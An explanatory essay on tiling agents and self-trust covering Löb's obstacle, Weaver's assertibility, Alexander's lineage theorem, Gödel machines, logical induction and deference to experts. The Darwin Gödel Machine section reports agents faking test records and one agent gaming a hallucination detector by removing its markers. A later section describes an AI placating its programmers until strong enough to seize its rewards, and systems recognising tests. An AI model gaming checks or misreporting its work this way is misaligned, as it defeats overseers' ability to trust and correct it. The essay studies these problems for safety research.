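People can rely on Peano arithmetic without being able to prove it consistent, but a machine that needs a proof before it does anything cannot. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether such a machine could approve a successor, meaning an agent that it builds, or turns itself into, to act in its place. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves successors much like itself, because the design then repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

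In their model, an agent has a goal and a formal theory T that describes its surroundings. It takes an action only if T proves that the action meets the goal. Suppose the agent controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is that the dam never overflows. Let Safe(*b*) be the statement that action *b* does not lead to an overflow. The agent opens a gate only after it finds a proof in T that doing so is safe.

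Now suppose the agent could build a faster controller with the same goal, theory and rule. The argument for approving it goes like this:

1. The agent may build the successor only if T proves that whatever the successor does is safe. So for every action *b*, T must prove "if the successor takes *b*, then Safe(*b*)".
2. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one at a time, because it does not know what they will be. If it could predict them all, it would hardly need the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.
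3. The agent does know the successor's rule. T therefore proves "if the successor takes *b*, then □Safe(*b*)", where □ means that T has a proof.
4. Getting from step 3 to step 1 requires □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*) for every *b*.
5. This is T's reflection principle for statements about safety. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for an action *b* only if T already proves Safe(*b*).

The argument therefore fails unless T proves that every possible action is safe, in which case the rule would never forbid anything. This failure is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could still prove each action on a short list safe and approve a successor that chooses only from that list, but the successor would then decide very little.

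The agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself this way, so the obstacle does not depend on the successor being stronger. A successor with a stronger theory is no easier to approve.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a similar problem. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved some statement. The machine cannot act on the report until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. If the machine can show that a proof exists but the proof is too long to write out, it cannot act on the statement at all.

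### Successors with weaker theories

An agent can approve a successor whose theory is weak enough. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic plus some facts about the dam. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the reflection principle of S₀, and let S₂ be S₁ plus the reflection principle of S₁. Three generations might then look like this:

- The first agent reasons in S₂. It considers a successor that acts only on proofs in S₁. S₂ proves that whatever S₁ proves is true, so the first agent approves.
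- The second agent reasons in S₁, and approves a successor that acts only on proofs in S₀ for the same reason.
- The third agent reasons in S₀ and cannot approve another agent that does. It could choose a successor with fewer induction axioms, but those run out too.

Each generation can prove less than the one before. In the game with gold and silver coins, for instance, S₁ can prove that the coins always run out, even with the elaborate kinds of coin that ε₀ requires, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. If the safety of a routine for the gates depended on this fact, the second agent could use the routine but the third would have to refuse it.

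Starting with a much stronger theory only delays the end. An agent could start with a single theory that combines S₀, S₁, S₂ and all the later theories and proves the reflection principle of each, but its first successor would need one particular theory from the list, such as the billionth. An agent that replaced itself once a second would use up a billion theories in about 32 years. Extending the list through the infinite ordinals doesn't help, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

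### Two repairs and their costs

An endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … would avoid the decline if each contained Peano arithmetic plus the reflection principle of the next, but the obvious version is inconsistent. Raising every index by 1 turns any proof in T₀ into one in T₁, and T₀ can prove this. Since T₀ also proves that whatever T₁ proves is true, it proves its own reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every statement.

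Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this by attaching a condition to the reflection principle. Their T*ₙ* has the axiom "if the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever T*ₙ*₊₁ proves is true". For any particular *n*, a calculation shows that the condition holds, so each agent can approve the next. The argument about raising indices would need a proof that the condition holds for all *n*, which would prove that set theory is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that.

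With this repair, however, T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every *n*, so it proves that the condition fails for some *n*. This amounts to proving that set theory is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. An agent that reasons this way might agree to wait until someone finds a contradiction in set theory before closing a gate.

The other repair, parametric polymorphism, gives every generation the same theory. It adds a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. The new axiom is that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

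This theory is consistent because its axiom is true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the axiom does not apply. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, then the axiom is also true when κ is 6, since it only asserts those statements with 5 in place of κ. The same step leads from 6 to 7 and so on.

The dam's agent now needs a proof that an action keeps the dam from overflowing for κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only on proofs that its actions are safe for κ steps, and by the axiom those actions really are safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, so the dam is safe for κ steps in total and the agent approves the successor. Someone outside the system can see that the argument works for every κ, and therefore that the dam never overflows.

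The agent itself cannot draw that conclusion, because it does not even know that κ is above 0. It is unclear what it would mean for a real agent to believe such a theory. The method is also better suited to goals whose failure would show up at a definite time, such as avoiding an overflow, than to goals such as eventually finishing a task.

### Assertibility

A simpler idea is to change the agent's rule so that a proof that A is provable counts as a proof of A. Weaver shows that this works for the assistant's reports but fails in other cases. For example, a machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half, so the rule doesn't let it act, even though either half should justify the action.

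The same happens with general statements. Let A(*n*) be "*n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". The theory can show that, for each *n*, it proves A(*n*), because either *n* codes no such proof, which a calculation confirms, or the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If it could then conclude "A(*n*) for every *n*", it would prove its own consistency. So no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can always make this step.

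Weaver instead adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect justification. The main axiom is that if A, then A is assertible. The converse is not an axiom, and the law that every statement is either true or false does not apply to statements about assertibility. The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. A machine allowed to act whenever it can show that A is assertible can therefore act on its assistant's report. It can also act on "either A is true or A is provable", because A is assertible in both cases.

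If the arithmetic that Weaver starts from is sound, the theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. But the machine cannot infer that a statement is true from its being assertible, so its builders have to decide, from outside, that assertibility is good enough. Each successor in a line would also add a layer of assertibility, because a parent could show only that it is assertible that its child's actions are assertibly safe. Weaver proves that no number of layers makes a false statement of arithmetic provable, so the builders could accept them all.

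Adding a step from "assertible" to "true" would bring back the liar paradox. The theory proves that a sentence denying its own assertibility is false, and therefore assertible. This causes no contradiction by itself, but with the extra step the theory would also prove the sentence true. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) adds a truth predicate alongside assertibility and proves that the combination is consistent. The system avoids the paradox by not assuming that every grammatical sentence has a meaning.

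### Putting a task off forever

An agent that trusts its successors too much can postpone an important task forever, a failure that Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox. Their paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, shows that in one logical model, simple designs either allow this failure or refuse obviously safe changes.

Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it does not matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's version of itself. Each version takes an action only if it has a proof that someone will eventually press the button, and each trusts the next version's proofs.

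On Monday the agent considers waiting. It knows that Tuesday's version will do something, since pressing the button always meets the rule, and that Tuesday's version will act only on a proof that some version will eventually press the button. Monday's agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed even if it waits, and it waits. Each later version reasons the same way about the next, so no version ever presses the button.

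Every version followed its rule and still proved something false. The sequence of theories with the condition about set theory has this fault even though it is consistent. Each agent can check that the condition holds for its own number, so each can trust the next and wait. The argument fails in the theory with κ, because an agent that cannot show that κ is greater than 0 cannot rely on the next version's proof.

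A deadline also removes the problem. If some version of the agent has to press the button by Friday, the version running on Friday can't leave it to a later one. But many important goals have no natural deadline, and a rule that lets an agent trust its successors on such goals has to allow less than full trust in their proofs.

### Alexander's theorem about lines of descent

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proves that a line of idealized machines must end after finitely many generations if each machine creates the next alone, knowing the new machine's code and that everything the new machine believes is true. The result resembles Charles Darwin's claim, which followed work by the botanist Andrew Knight, that no organism fertilises itself for an endless series of generations.

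The proof uses the ordinal scale from Alexander's earlier work, which uses computer programs as codes for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. In general, a program is a valid code if everything it prints is a valid code, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose codes it prints. For example, a program that prints codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω.

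1. Imagine telling the child to spend eternity listing every valid code it can think of.
2. The parent knows the child's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly this list. It does not have to run P.
3. The parent knows that the child believes only truths, so it knows that everything on the list is a valid code. It therefore knows that P is one too.
4. P stands for an ordinal above everything on the child's list. The parent therefore ranks above the child.

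A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a line of such machines must end. The argument also applies to a machine that rewrites itself or picks one of several possible children at random, as long as it knows that all of them are truthful.

Alexander allows the child to be faster and better at practical tasks than its parent, but mathematical knowledge must decline from parent to child. This knowledge is idealized, in that a machine already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Two parents can also escape the limit if each writes part of the child's code, keeps that part secret and trusts the other. Both can then trust the child, though neither knows its full code. The child's rank still has an upper limit if a single machine created both parents and could work out the child's full code and truthfulness from the parents' code and truthfulness.

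Real builders rarely know that their creation believes only truths, and the developers of a language model usually know that some of its output is false. If the system keeps learning after its release, its later knowledge also depends on data that its builders have not seen. A parent can easily build a child that ranks higher than itself if it doesn't have to know that the child is truthful. For example, an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can write a short program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic plus its reflection principle. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the program is truthful and ranks higher than the agent, but the agent cannot prove that the program is truthful.

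A machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself. Alexander notes that such a machine cannot know the copy is truthful, because it would then also know that it is truthful itself, which a version of Gödel's theorem rules out.

### Is proof the right standard?

Many improvements avoid the Löbian obstacle. For example, an agent that wants to replace a slow multiplication routine with a faster one can analyze the two pieces of code and prove that they always give the same answers. It does not need to trust anyone's future proofs. Existing tools prove facts like this about real programs. The obstacle appears only when the successor will base its own decisions on proofs that its predecessor has not seen.

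Another way around it is to keep part of the system fixed. A fixed guard at the dam could check a proof for every command before any gate moves, while the planner that suggests commands rewrites itself freely. The operators wouldn't need to trust the planner, just as we don't need to trust a mathematician whose proof Lean's kernel has checked. One commenter on *Tiling Agents* proposed a design of this kind, in which the AI could change its beliefs but not its methods of thinking and deciding. The commenter admitted that this restriction might keep the AI from becoming very clever.

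Yudkowsky's announcement of *Tiling Agents* explains why ordinary testing might not be enough for the most dangerous changes. If an AI rewrites the code that represents its goals 1,000 times, and each change independently has a 0.1% chance of ruining those goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Reducing the risk to one in a million per change would lower the total to 0.1%, but showing by testing that the risk is that low would take about three million tests of each change without a failure. A proof avoids this separate risk for each change if its axioms are true. The axioms may be false, but all the changes share that one risk.

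This is a good argument for demanding very high confidence in changes to goals, though an AI may not need to make a thousand of them. A fixed guard avoids that risk by never letting anything rewrite the most important code, and for a dam it may be enough. The guard becomes less useful as the system does more, because someone has to specify what counts as safe and the guard cannot improve. If the planner proposes building a separate machine at another dam, the guard has to evaluate a system that will make its own decisions, which raises the same obstacle again. The builders could program the guard to accept any machine with an identical guard, but that rule would not cover machines with better guards.

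Yudkowsky concedes that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. That is much easier than building a chess computer, but anyone who understands chess should be able to do it. Another commenter objected that there may be so many possible AI designs that work on one of them is unlikely to matter. This objection looks stronger now, since today's most capable systems are neural networks that do not choose their actions by proving theorems. They help build their successors under human supervision, and no one requires a proof of safety first.

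### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, requires a proof before it rewrites its own program. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its program, its environment and a measure of success. While one part of the program works on the machine's tasks, another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would lead to more expected success than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

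Schmidhuber argues that every such rewrite is the best available one, because the alternative, continuing to search, already includes all the rewrites the machine might find later. But the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and for most changes to a complex program no one can write such a proof. A rewrite that leaves later decisions to a new proof-based program may also run into the Löbian obstacle. In his announcement, Yudkowsky calls Schmidhuber's criterion for switching programs underspecified.

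The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It is a growing archive of coding agents, all of which use the same unchanging language model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have a better chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it.
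3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. The improvements also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model. The system improved less without the archive, or when a fixed agent did all the editing.

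So a system can build a better successor, as measured by task performance, without proving anything about it. But the agents improved only the software around the language model, which did not change. The archive and the rule for choosing parents were also fixed, so the Darwin Gödel Machine is a changing system inside an outer procedure that it cannot edit.

It also illustrates Yudkowsky's worry about tests. Some agents wrote fake records of tests on their code that they had not run. When Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce this behaviour, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. A bad successor gets a low score on ordinary programming tasks, but its score may go up if the change affects how the system reports its own behaviour.

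In work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), a team that included Schmidhuber found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do. Their system therefore scores an agent partly on its descendants' results, which is closer to what the original Gödel machine was supposed to prove.

### Tiling without proofs of safety

Recent theory has mostly moved from agents that prove their actions safe to agents that maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes the general problem as finding out when agents with a set of properties will not choose to change them. Löb's theorem does not directly apply to probabilistic reasoning, so there is some hope of simpler results.

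Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove several such results for updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10, but before the toss you would have wanted to commit to paying. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself into an agent that would.

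In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. The theorem also assumes a fair world, where rewards depend only on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Suppose a robot could solder its circuits so that it will turn left at the next crossing. It could also pretend to solder them and then turn left anyway. In a fair world both plans earn the same reward, so the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything in advance has no later decisions to trust, and no real agent can plan that way.

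Their main theorem is about an agent that makes each decision when it comes up. Such an agent can get stuck. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It would do better to become an agent that plans both choices together. The theorem therefore assumes that there are no traps of this kind. It also assumes that:

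- Each self-modification changes only one response and cannot set off others.
- The agent knows the rule by which it will decide in future, though not what it will decide.
- It expects its future best choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can now evaluate.

Under these conditions and a similar assumption of fairness, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Unlike the agent at the dam, it reaches this conclusion from general knowledge of how it decides, without predicting its decisions. The last assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes it by allowing an error in the agent's estimate. An agent whose estimates are slightly off could then prefer a self-modification by at most a similar amount. For the preference to disappear, the errors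 must shrink toward zero as the agent learns, for all self-modifications at once.

These results are about stability rather than safety. The theorem applies equally to an agent that wants to flood the valley and one that wants to protect it, and neither has a reason to change. The theorem compares self-modification with no self-modification, and does not cover building a more capable agent from scratch. Demski and colleagues hope to extend such results to the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions, but say they are still a long way from giving practical advice.

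## Trusting a stronger reasoner without proof

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, played much better chess than its programmers. They could not have predicted its moves by their own thinking, because then they could have played just as well by making those moves themselves. But they could predict that it would beat them. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being less sure what a better player will do but more sure how the game will end.

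Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought very unlikely is bad news if Deep Blue makes it, because its search probably found something you missed, but good news if RandomBlue does, because the move is probably a blunder.

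This kind of unpredictability disappears in noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play. Predicting that Deep Blue will win also requires knowing that its code searches for winning moves. If IBM had built an equally strong program to lose as quickly as possible, the program's skill would have been a reason to expect it to lose.

### Reasoning about a successor in the abstract

Like Deep Blue's programmers, an agent that wants to rely on a more capable successor has to reason from the successor's goal and method rather than its exact actions. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). They argue that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not capture this kind of reasoning.

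A real reasoner can read the code of a more capable successor and still not know what the successor will do, because there are too many steps to work through. This is called logical uncertainty. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* illustrates it with a box containing an elaborate machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Someone can have complete plans of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. The usual model of an agent leaves out this uncertainty, because it assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent had its successor's code, it would know what the successor would do in every situation and would not need to take anything on trust.

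The agenda also contrasts a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might use existing tools to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has to run a whole war and will come up with strategies nobody expected, so any case for relying on it must rest on how it makes decisions.

### How probability softens Löb's limit

The agent at the dam could not approve its successor because it needed a proof that whatever the successor proved safe really was safe. An agent that reasons with probabilities can instead accept, say, a 99.9% chance that an action is safe if the successor judges it safe. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

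The proof of Löb's theorem fails if □A means "A has a probability of at least 90%" instead of "A has a proof". The proof needs the rule that □(A → B) and □A together give □B. Suppose we roll a fair ten-sided die, where A is "the result is not 1" and B is "the result is neither 1 nor 2". A has a probability of 90%. "If A, then B" is false only when the result is 2, so it also has a probability of 90%. But B has a probability of only 80%, so □B is false.

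Self-reference still causes trouble. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A system that always knows its own probabilities exactly cannot give this statement a stable probability. If it gives less than 30%, it knows the statement is true and should give it 100%. If it gives 30% or more, it knows the statement is false and should give it 0%.

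Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around this in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language of this kind cannot define its own truth. Their system knows its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. For every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

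Here P(φ) is the probability the system assigns to φ, and P('φ') is the system's own term for that number. So if the probability lies between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does.

The system gives the troublesome statement a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this number lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, or within any narrower range around 30%, but it can't tell which side of 30% the number falls on. It gives a 30% chance that the number is slightly lower, which is what the statement asserts, so 30% is the right probability for the statement.

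*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof that such a system exists:

1. Take any way of assigning probabilities that is coherent and certain of a given theory, such as set theory.
2. List all the true statements that place one of its probabilities between two fractions.
3. Some assignments are certain of everything on this list, though the original one may not be.
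4. By a fixed-point theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, at least one assignment is certain of everything on its own list.

The proof does not show how to compute that assignment. The formula also covers only a system's knowledge of itself. A system that satisfies it can know very precisely that it is 90% sure of something false, and it learns nothing about any other system. Nor can it be certain that the formula holds for all of its own sentences, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction.

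Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the result did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle. That would take a computable version of the result and a worked account of an agent that uses it to modify itself. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* adds that many of the obstacles from Gödel's work carry over to early probabilistic logics, citing Fallenstein's "Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic".

### Trusting one's own later beliefs

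Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016), is computable and comes closer to trust. A logical inductor is a program that gives mathematical statements new probabilities every day, while a slower program lists theorems one by one. The probabilities can be read as prices, so if a statement has a probability of 70%, a share that pays $1 if it is true costs 70 cents. By definition, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor's prices while risking only a limited amount.

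Let Pₙ be the inductor's probabilities on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. The self-trust property is roughly

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

If the inductor conditions on later giving φ a probability above *p*, its current probability for φ is at least about *p*. For example, let φ be the statement that some very distant digit of π is odd. Suppose the inductor gives φ a probability of 50% today, and gives a 50% probability to the statement that it will assign φ more than 99% by day *m*. Then it must give the conjunction of these two statements a probability of at least about 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5%.

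If the property kept failing, a trader could profit from the failures. Suppose the inductor repeatedly sold shares for 80 cents, with each sale cancelled unless the share's later price was above 90 cents. A trader could buy at 80 cents, sell at more than 90, and repeat this without limit.

The exact theorem replaces the supposition with a weight:

Eₙ(1(φ) · Ind(Pₘ(φ) > *p*)) ≳ *p* · Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φ) > *p*)).

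Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day *n*, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later probability is *p* or less, then rises gradually to 1 as the probability becomes clearly greater than *p*. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

The gradual rise deals with a statement φ such as "on day *m*, this statement will have a probability below 30%". The later probability will be extremely close to 30%, and if it is slightly above, φ is false. A sharp boundary would require the inductor to give φ a probability of at least 30% exactly when φ is false. With a gradual one, cases this close to 30% have almost no weight. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limited-precision access to future beliefs, much like the access to present beliefs in the 2013 result.

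Self-trust of this kind holds only in the long run, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They also describe a size problem for agents that would use an inductor to plan. On any day, the inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has no probability for it.

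More importantly, the theorem applies only to one process that keeps running, so it gives the inductor no reason to trust a differently built successor, even one that computes faster. It also doesn't cover goals, because a logical inductor has only beliefs.

### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Philosophers have discussed a similar kind of self-trust in people since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle of Reflection. Let π be your present credences, or degrees of belief. Then for any claim A,

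π(A, given that your later credence in A will be *t*) = *t*.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes the idea that you should treat your future self as an expert. If you are certain that you will be 90% sure of something tomorrow, you should be 90% sure of it today.

Two well-known counterexamples date from 1991. William Talbott imagined someone who has spaghetti for dinner and knows that in a year he will have forgotten what he ate. He will then think it fairly unlikely that he had spaghetti that evening, but this is no reason to doubt it now. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people believe they can fly. Someone who has just taken it should expect to believe this soon, but should not believe it now.

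In both cases the later credence comes from something other than learning. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) proves that a change from present credences to a set of possible later ones can be represented as learning from evidence if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. This also explains why Reflection suits a logical inductor, whose beliefs change only because it has done more thinking and seen more theorems.

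Van Fraassen argued that every rational person must satisfy Reflection, because a bookmaker could offer anyone who violates it a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) replies that this argument works only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the person's credences, and that there is no reason to assume this.

### When to let an expert decide

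Reflection also has a version for other people, which is that you should adopt an expert's credences when you learn them. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show that this fails for modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions deserve deference.

Suppose your car's brakes are either faulty or fine, and you think both equally likely. You know that if they are faulty, your mechanic will be 90% sure that they are, and if they are fine, he will be 80% sure that they are fine. When you learn that he is 90% sure they are faulty, you can be certain that they are. He could be certain too if he knew how his confidence depends on the state of the brakes, but he doesn't. Reflection requires you to be only 90% sure, as he is, so you violate it even though you have good reason to consult him.

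A popular repair is to adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning what the expert's actual credences are. This is too weak, because it allows you to defer to a mechanic who is always 80% sure of the wrong answer. If he learned what his own credences were, he would be able to work out the right answer, just as you would.

Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to someone is to prefer, for any decision, to have it made with their opinions rather than your own. Say new brakes cost $600, and driving with faulty ones costs you $1,000 on average. If you decide alone, keeping the old brakes costs you $500 on average, which is better than $600. Now let the mechanic decide on your behalf:

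- If the brakes are faulty, he expects keeping them to cost 0.9 × $1,000 = $900, so he replaces them.
- If they are fine, he expects keeping them to cost 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, so he leaves them alone.

You pay $600 in the first case and nothing in the second, or $300 on average. Deferring to him saves you $200.

The principle that captures this is Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number *t*,

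E_π(X, given that E(X) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*,

where E(X) is the expert's estimate of X and E_π is yours. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, you estimate at least *t* too. Let X be what you save by replacing the brakes, which is $400 if they are faulty and −$600 if they are fine. With faulty brakes, the mechanic's estimate is 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 600 = $300. If you learn that his estimate is at least $300, yours becomes $400.

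Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert decide, whatever the decision. To prove one direction, suppose Total Trust fails, so that for some X and *t*, you expect X to be worth less than *t* in the cases where the expert estimates it at *t* or more. Now suppose the choice is between X and a fixed payment slightly below *t*. The expert picks X in exactly those cases, and in them you expect X to be worth less than the payment, so you expect to do better by taking the payment yourself.

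You can trust the expert on every yes-or-no claim and still expect to lose by following the expert's advice on a bet. In one of their examples, there are three possibilities, to which you give probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet gains 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. You trust the expert's probabilities for every claim about which possibility is actual, and the expert will recommend the bet whichever one it is. Yet by your own probabilities, the bet loses 0.26 on average.

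Total Trust does not require the expert to be well calibrated. In an example adapted from *local trust*, Alice forecasts rain for 40 days:

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 10 | 7 |
| 10% | 20 | 1 |

Alice is overconfident when she says 75%. Suppose a daily bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. She would take it whenever she says 75% or 90%, losing $20 in total on the 75% days but gaining $280 on the 90% days. Without her, you would have to treat all 40 days alike, so your best choice would be never to bet. With a record like this, you can expect to do at least as well by giving Alice any decision that depends only on whether it rains. You may still not want her advice on anything else. As Dorst and colleagues point out, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last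 weekend's bananas.

### Able advisers with other aims

In the theorem about Total Trust, the expert supplies opinions, and the payoffs are your own. Suppose instead that the mechanic earns $200 from each replacement and cares about nothing else. His opinions about the brakes are as good as before, but he replaces them whether or not they are faulty. You now pay $600 every time, which is $100 more than if you had ignored him. Asking for his opinion and deciding yourself doesn't help, because he will say the brakes are faulty either way.

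Greater skill doesn't help either. If he could diagnose brakes perfectly, you would still pay $600. Whether you should let him decide depends on how likely he is to share your aims. If that probability is *h*, letting him decide costs 300*h* + 600(1 − *h*) dollars on average, which is less than $500 only if *h* is above 1/3. Under Demski and colleagues' definition of trust, which takes aims into account from the start, you trust an agent if you would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. You would prefer to modify this mechanic, so you don't trust him in this sense.

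A weaker reasoner who hands over decisions needs evidence that the stronger one is competent and has suitable aims. A track record is better evidence of competence than of aims. A mechanic who guesses, with a 50% chance of being right each time, will get ten diagnoses in a row right about once in 1,024 attempts, while one who is right 95% of the time will do so about 60% of the time. Ten correct diagnoses therefore favour skill over guessing by about 600 to 1.

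A record of correct diagnoses may not distinguish an honest mechanic from an equally skilled one who cheats only customers who will never get a second opinion. If you had all ten diagnoses checked at another garage, and both mechanics knew you would, they were equally likely to get them right, so the record favours neither. This problem is hard to avoid, because scoring an adviser means finding out whether the advice was good, and an adviser who expects you to find out has a reason to behave well. An able system can act as if it had good aims, whereas nobody can win chess games by pretending to be good at chess.

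We can also often recognize a reasoner's ability without knowing its aims. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could tell that its builders were highly intelligent without any idea of what the machine was for.

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives two reasons not to infer good aims from great ability. If programmers punish an AI for trying to control its own rewards, it may learn to placate them until it is strong enough to succeed. A system may also understand what its makers wanted without wanting it. For example, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

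A record can still provide some evidence of aims if it includes real opportunities to cheat. If a mechanic could charge a customer who knows nothing about cars $200 for unnecessary brake work, but tells her the brakes are fine, he is probably honest about sums of that size, though he might not be if he stood to gain a million dollars. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, because people have to stage the opportunity and the system may recognise the test.

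Deep Blue's programmers did not need this kind of evidence, because they had written the code that defined which positions counted as good. Nobody writes a trained neural network's goals into code, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training.
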